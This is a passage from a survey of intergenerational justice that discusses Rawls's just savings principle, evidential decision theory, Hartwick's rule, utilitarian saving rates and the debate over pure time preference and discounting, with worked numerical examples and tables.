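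Mogensen argues that Rawls's theory needed evidential decision theory all along, in reply to the worry that using it for this one problem is as ad hoc as the ties of sentiment. Suppose two parties must choose between principles P and Q, and something terrible happens if they disagree. Rawlsians ignore this danger because the parties are in identical positions and will choose alike. An evidential reasoner can ignore it too, because their own choice shows what the other will do. A causal reasoner must assign the other's choice a probability that does not depend on their own, so the harm from disagreement may affect which principle is better. Mogensen grants that some assumptions would remove the difficulty, such as that the other party is equally likely to choose P or Q, but those assumptions need a defence.

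His other reason is that the parties choose principles partly for the sake of their own starting places in life. Those places are already settled for anyone who is alive and reasoning, so the choice can only be evidence of whether they are good or bad, not a cause.

Mogensen does not claim that this settles how much the parties save, which depends on how they deal with uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that they belong to the first generation. In the example, they expect to consume

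4*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 4*p*

if they choose saving, and 6 if they do not. Saving is better when *p* is below one half. Mogensen allows for cautious parties who consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value. These parties would save if the highest value of *p* in their range were below one half. If the range included 1, they would be back at maximin and save nothing. Evidential reasoning defeats the dominance argument, but Arrow's argument from the worst-off generation survives if the parties are cautious enough.

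The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has proposed a harder case, in which one available principle would have the first generation consume everything and leave no descendants. The parties seem able to infer that they are the first generation, since nobody else would be around to choose this principle. They would then choose it because it gives them the most to consume. Excluding the principle because it reveals who they are may not work, since the veil of ignorance is meant to stop people from favouring themselves over others, and there would be no others if the parties chose it. Rawls's rule against principles that name particular people does not exclude it either, because it could require every generation to save nothing and have no children.

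Mogensen answers that the inference works only if the parties think their choice causally determines whether later generations exist. They could then reason that they must come first, because later people's existence depends on the choice and their own does not. If the choice is only evidence, nobody's existence depends on it. The parties would learn from choosing the principle that they belong to the poor first generation. Choosing to save would leave open the possibility that they belong to a later, richer one, which they may well prefer.

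This blocks the inference but does not guarantee that the parties would choose saving. If the first generation could consume 7 units by using up its capital, the parties would be certain of 7 without saving under Gustafsson's principle. With saving they would expect 8 − 4*p*, which is more only if *p* is below one quarter. Maximin would favour extinction, because the worst outcome is 7 without saving and 4 with it, even though the parties did not know which generation they belonged to.

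### Wall's charge against the difference principle

If a Rawlsian gives up maximin for saving, it is fair to ask why the worst-off should have such strong priority within a generation. Wall (2003), in *Just savings and the difference principle*, argues that the foundation of Rawls's later savings principle gives us reason to replace the difference principle with a less egalitarian one.

The alternative he has in mind is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike the difference principle, it lets large enough gains to better-off people outweigh a loss to worse-off ones. If the value of an income is its square root, then over the first four generations in Picchio's example, no saving gives a total value of 5.7 and Rawls's principle gives 7.2, so the first generation should save. For two contemporaries, the same rule gives incomes of 4 and 6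 a total value of 4.4, and incomes of 3 and 12 a total of 5.2. The second distribution therefore ranks higher even though the poorer person has less, a ranking the difference principle would not allow.

In a later reprint, *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* (2017), Wall states that the tension disappears only if the difference principle follows from prioritarian justice, given certain facts. A Rawlsian would then have to abandon the difference principle wherever those facts did not hold. According to Picchio, Wall also thinks that prioritarian reasoning would lead the parties to a principle much like positive saving.

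Picchio rejects the premise. He thinks the difference principle only superficially resembles prioritarianism, because Rawls based it on reciprocity. Ferret Mas (2023), in *Rawls's Difference Principle, the Trickle-Down Economy and Climate Change*, strengthens this reply with a reading that also fits Rawls's later denial that a society must keep growing richer. In his view, once everyone has a social minimum, the difference principle forbids only inequalities that harm the least advantaged, so a society may use its resources for goals other than raising incomes, such as protecting the climate for future generations.

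On this reading, saving does not have to deprive the poor of anything the difference principle entitles them to. A society can save part of what it could have given them, as long as they have the minimum and the rich do not gain at their expense. This is the best available reply to Wall.

The reply is less successful at explaining why a generation must save at all. Reciprocity can justify the difference principle because contemporaries can each gain from shared arrangements. Generations do not all gain from saving in this way, and indirect reciprocity does not explain why the first generation must save, since it has received nothing. Wall can still ask why justice allows that generation to lose for the sake of richer people born later, when it would never require a poor person to lose for the sake of richer people alive today.

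## Rival saving rules and the dispute over discounting

Two rules answer Wall's question without a separate savings principle. Maximin, applied directly to generations, never allows a poor generation to lose so that a richer one can gain. The utilitarian rule adds up the welfare of all generations, so it allows a poor generation to lose whenever later people gain more than it loses. It can require that generation to save most of its income.

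### Solow's constant consumption

In *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources* (1973, published in a journal in 1974), the American economist Robert Solow applied maximin to each generation's own consumption, leaving out any ties of sentiment between generations. Under this rule, the best path has the highest consumption per person that a society can sustain forever.

When machines are the only capital, this is the zero net saving that Arrow found. Solow worried that the rule takes the initial capital as given. It keeps a poor society poor and gives no reason why anyone should have built up capital in the first place.

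He then added a resource that people can use up, such as oil. Population is constant, and output is

*Y = K^a R^b*,

where *K* is the stock of machines and *R* is the amount of the resource used that year. A 1% increase in machines raises output by *a*%, and a 1% increase in resource use raises it by *b*%. Production needs some of the resource every year and the stock is finite, so it might seem that consumption must eventually fall. Solow found that it can stay constant for ever if *a* is greater than *b*.

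Hartwick (1977), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources*, identified the saving rule behind this path. The rule is that society invests all its resource rents (the market value of the resource it uses) in machines. With this technology, the rents are always the share *b* of output.

For example, let *a* be 0.3 and *b* be 0.1. A society has 300 units of machines and produces 100 units a year. It invests the 10 units of rent and consumes the other 90.

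| Year | Machines | Resource used that year | Resource left | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1 | 15 | 100 | 90 |
| 30 | 600 | 0.125 | 3.75 | 100 | 90 |
| 90 | 1,200 | 0.016 | 0.94 | 100 | 90 |

Each time machines double, the society needs only an eighth as much of the resource to produce the same output. A stock that would run out in 15 years at the initial rate of use therefore lasts forever. If *a* and *b* were equal, doubling the machines would only halve resource use, and total use would eventually exceed any stock.

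On this path, the society adds 10 units of machines each year and uses up resources worth 10 at that year's prices, so its net saving is zero if capital includes the resource. The result depends heavily on the assumption that machines can replace the resource almost without limit. By year 90, for example, the society produces its original output with a sixty-fourth of the original resource input.

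Following Hartwick's rule doesn't by itself guarantee the best path. According to *The Sustainable Program in Solow's Model* (2002), Cairns and Yang complained that an earlier paper had not shown that the rule leads to a unique outcome, let alone the highest consumption. In the example, a society that decided never to touch half its resource could also invest its rents and keep consumption constant, but at 83 instead of 90.

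Solow's worry about poverty also remains. With the same resource and only 30 units of machines, the society could consume 54 a year forever. It would invest its rents in more machines, but under maximin its people would never become richer.

### Overlapping lives

These results assume that generations do not overlap. *Rawlsian Growth* (Phelps and Riley 1978) drops that assumption, so the young can repay the old for saving. Suppose a young generation invests 10 units, which become 15 by the time it is old. The next generation can give the old 12 of these and keep 3. If it leaves the 3 in production, capital grows and nobody loses.

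This possibility weakens the premise that nobody can compensate an earlier generation for saving, but it does not guarantee progress. If the young could transfer unlimited amounts to the old, maximin would require them to hand over their gains until both generations were equally well off. Silvestre (2002), in *Progress and conservation under Rawls's maximin principle*, found that progress is compatible with maximin only if both these transfers are limited and the stock one generation leaves also gives later generations benefits they do not pay for. Silvestre also found that under mild assumptions maximin makes conservation incompatible with progress.

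### The utilitarian saving rate

A utilitarian compares the welfare lost by saving with the welfare gained later. Suppose people give up one unit of consumption this year, invest it at a return *r*, and have 1 + *r* more units next year. Pure time preference, at a rate ρ, divides the value of that gain by 1 + ρ. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, people will also be richer next year, so an extra unit will add less to their welfare.

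Economists usually assume that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls by about η% when consumption rises by 1%, so η measures aversion to inequality. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra unit for the richer person counts 35% as much as one for the poorer person when η is 1.5, and 12.5% as much when η is 3.

On the best path, moving a unit from one year to the next neither raises nor lowers total welfare:

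*1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η*.

For small rates, this is approximately

*r = ρ + ηg*.

To find how much society should save, suppose that capital always earns the same return, so that income is *rK*. If people save a share *s* of their income, capital grows at the rate *sr*. Consumption grows at the same rate, so *g = sr*. Substituting this into the formula gives

*s = (r − ρ)/(ηr)*.

The table applies this to a society with an income of 100, a return of 4% and an η of 1.5.

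| Pure time preference | Saving in the first year | Consumption in the first year | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 2% |
| 2% | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1.3% |
| 4% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Without pure time preference, a utilitarian society saves two-thirds of its income, and its consumption takes about 41 years to reach the 100 that people could have had from the start. If the rate of pure time preference is 4%, equal to the return on capital, the society saves nothing and follows the same path as under maximin.

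A utilitarian can also save less by caring more about inequality. If η were 3, the saving rate without pure time preference would be one-third, the same as with η at 1.5 and ρ at 2%. As η rises further, saving approaches zero and the utilitarian path approaches the maximin one.

### Arrow's case for pure time preference

Arrow (1995) returned to saving more than twenty years after his papers on Rawls, in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, a lecture prompted by climate policy. He cited estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two-thirds of income if ρ is zero. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey, who first derived the saving rule, had also remarked that it required far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

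Arrow considered the term ηg fairly uncontroversial, since people have less reason to make sacrifices for others who will be richer. He also found the case against ρ forceful. A moral principle should not treat people differently merely because of who they are, and living later does not seem a morally relevant difference.

But Arrow thought the economist Tjalling Koopmans had given a "crushing answer" to this. Koopmans showed that, in a world that lasts for ever, a ranking of consumption paths must favour earlier benefits if it is continuous and always ranks a path higher when someone gains and nobody loses.

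Arrow explained the point with an investment that only the first generation can make. In his example, income is 100 every year, and each unit people give up in the first year provides 0.04 units in every later year. Without pure time preference, a small gain repeated forever outweighs any finite loss, so if the first generation gives up less than its whole income, it should give up more.

Arrow admitted that such an opportunity is artificial, but replied that a ranking should give acceptable answers in any physically possible case. He also offered a "weak Koopmans argument", which relies only on the two-thirds burden in an economy where everyone can invest. He concluded that pure time preference must be positive and tentatively suggested a rate of about 1% a year. That rate gives a discount rate on consumption of just under 3% with growth of 1.2%, and 4% with growth of 2%.

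However, a rate of 1% removes little of the burden. In the table, society still saves half its income, and in the one-off case with an η of 1.5, the first generation gives up 59 of its 100 units. If high saving is unacceptable in itself, the argument supports a higher ρ than Arrow proposed, a higher η, or a different rule.

Some economists would avoid the moral question by taking the discount rate from markets. The United States government did so for public projects, setting a rate of 10% in 1972 and revising it to 7% in 1992. A benefit of $1 in fifty years is worth 61 cents today at 1%, 14 cents at 4% and less than 1 cent at 10%. Arrow argued that even this approach doesn't require high rates. Taxes for public investment displace a good deal of private consumption as well as private investment, and US treasury bills, which are nearly riskless, earned an average of only 1% after inflation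 between 1889 and 1978.

### Favouring one's own generation

Arrow did not think the argument for pure time preference refuted the intuition that all generations should count equally. He suggested that morality might allow each generation to give its own welfare extra weight while treating all later generations alike. He drew on Scheffler's view that moral obligations can be agent-relative, meaning they depend partly on who is acting. A 1994 survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney fits this pattern, since respondents gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, the later benefits would count for 37% as much as the earlier ones.

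As in Dasgupta's equilibrium, each generation must predict how its successors will use what it leaves. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed this situation as a game in 1968. Arrow observed that the outcome is roughly the same as if every generation discounted the future at a constant rate, though none does. Suppose generations are 30 years apart, the return is 4% a year, η is 1.5, and each generation gives its own welfare twice the weight of any later generation's. They would save as much as a utilitarian with a ρ of about 0.8% a year, which is close to the rate Arrow suggested.

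Arrow takes this as a foundation for positive pure time preference. It is a better explanation of why a generation may refuse an extreme sacrifice than the claim that later welfare matters less. But it does not show that the resulting saving is just. In *Edmund S. Phelps*, an autobiographical essay for the Nobel Prize, Phelps describes the outcome of his game as under-saving by every generation. Each generation would like its successors to save more than they do.

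In 1973 Arrow complained that ties of sentiment work much like discounting. His later proposal also gives the present generation more weight than its successors, but it counts every later generation, so it does not lead to a sawtooth path.

### The case for equal weight

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the basic argument against pure time preference in *The Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that, from a universal point of view, the time at which a man exists "cannot affect the value of his happiness". Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", and the economist Roy Harrod called pure time preference a polite name for "rapacity". Solow thought that people deliberating together about policy should act as if the rate of pure time preference were zero.

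People are often impatient about their own futures, but this does not justify discounting other people's. A person who spends too much when young has less in old age, but when a generation spends too much, it is later generations who have less.

Rawls rejected both pure time preference and the burden of saving that utilitarianism would impose. *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls' Just Savings Principle* (Figuieres, Long and Tidball, 2016) reports that he accepted that giving later people less weight may improve a defective criterion, but took the need for it as a sign of having started from the wrong conception. HET Website quotes him as saying that such devices "simply mitigate the consequences of mistaken principles". On this view, the two-thirds saving rate is evidence against adding up welfare, but it is not evidence about how much later people matter.

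An impartial utilitarian can accept one reason for discounting, which is that later generations may never exist. Suppose humanity has a probability *p* of dying out each year. Its chance of surviving is then multiplied by 1 − *p* each year, so a utilitarian who maximises expected welfare reduces the weight on later welfare at the same rate. Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, in *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, consider this the most solid justification for discounting but point out that it supports only a very small rate. They find the figure in the British government's Stern Review of climate economics (2007), about 0.1% a year, reasonable.

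At that rate, the recommended saving in the table falls only from 67% to 65%. In Arrow's one-off case, the first generation should stop saving at 91 of its 100 units. Allowing for the risk of extinction answers the strict form of Koopmans's argument, because it makes the total expected gain finite, but it hardly reduces the burden of saving.

Llavador and colleagues also asked what maximin recommends when nobody knows how long humanity will last. They imagined an observer who maximises the expected welfare of the worst-off generation that ever lives. If society has only a fixed stock to consume, this observer chooses the same path as a utilitarian who discounts for extinction. Because both give later generations less, the last generation to exist is always the worst-off, so the two calculations are the same. But in a sufficiently productive economy, the maximin observer can ignore extinction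 and keep welfare constant, while the utilitarian would almost starve the early generations, even after discounting for extinction.

Longtermists hold that the welfare of the vast number of people who may live in the future should be a dominant concern today. Some of them may therefore accept a burden that Arrow thought nobody could accept. According to Mogensen, longtermism has been gaining ground even among philosophers who do not judge actions by their consequences alone. He thinks it is too early to say whether a Rawlsian theory supports modest or very demanding duties to the future, because Rawlsians must first explain how the parties choose a savings principle, which is the problem his evidential reading addresses.

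Discounting can also harm later people in a way that maximin never would. In Solow's resource economy, a utilitarian with any positive ρ chooses a path on which consumption eventually falls towards zero, even though constant consumption is possible. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, say this offends our sense of justice. The fall in consumption follows from the formula *r = ρ + ηg*. As machines accumulate and the resource runs down, the return on machines, *r*, falls towards zero, and once it is below ρ, consumption growth, *g*, must be negative.

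### The mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky described discounting as a "dictatorship of the present", because once one path ranks above another, no change in the welfare of sufficiently distant generations can reverse the ranking. She proposed adding a second term that depends only on welfare in the very long run. But in many economies no path is best by her criterion, because society can always do better by delaying its move towards the long-run goal a little longer.

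The mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion, named partly after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, instead adds the welfare of the worst-off generation:

*(1 − w) × discounted sum of welfare + w × welfare of the worst-off generation*,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, showed that a best path exists in a familiar model of capital accumulation. For part of that path, consumption stays at a minimum level, which the criterion itself determines.

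In the economy used for the utilitarian table, with ρ at 1%, consumption starts at this minimum and later grows at 2% a year. In the next table, each generation is the people of a single year.

| Weight on the worst-off | Minimum consumption | Years at the minimum | Consumption after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 8 | 134 |
| 0.8 | 65 | 15 | 130 |
| 1 | 100 | for ever | 100 |

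With a weight of 0.8, the first people consume 30% more than under the utilitarian rule, and people fifty years later consume about 5% less. The early generations still save, but from a higher standard of living. Figuieres and colleagues proved more generally that the gap between the richest and poorest generations is smaller under this criterion than under discounted utilitarianism. In their own worked example, a greater weight on the worst-off also raises the minimum and lengthens the initial period of equality.

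They consider these properties consistent with parts of Rawls's just savings principle. A society that starts with little capital first accumulates more and then approaches a steady state, much as in Rawls's two stages. But they acknowledge that other criteria, including ordinary discounted utilitarianism, can produce the same pattern. In Long's model, the steady state depends on how much capital society starts with. Rawls would end net saving once just institutions are secure, but the formula does not refer to institutions.

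The criterion also does not settle the dispute over pure time preference, because its first term still discounts later welfare, and a critic such as Sidgwick would object to that. The weight *w* also needs a defence, since the choice between 0.5 and 0.8 determines how much the poorest generation must give up for people who will be richer.
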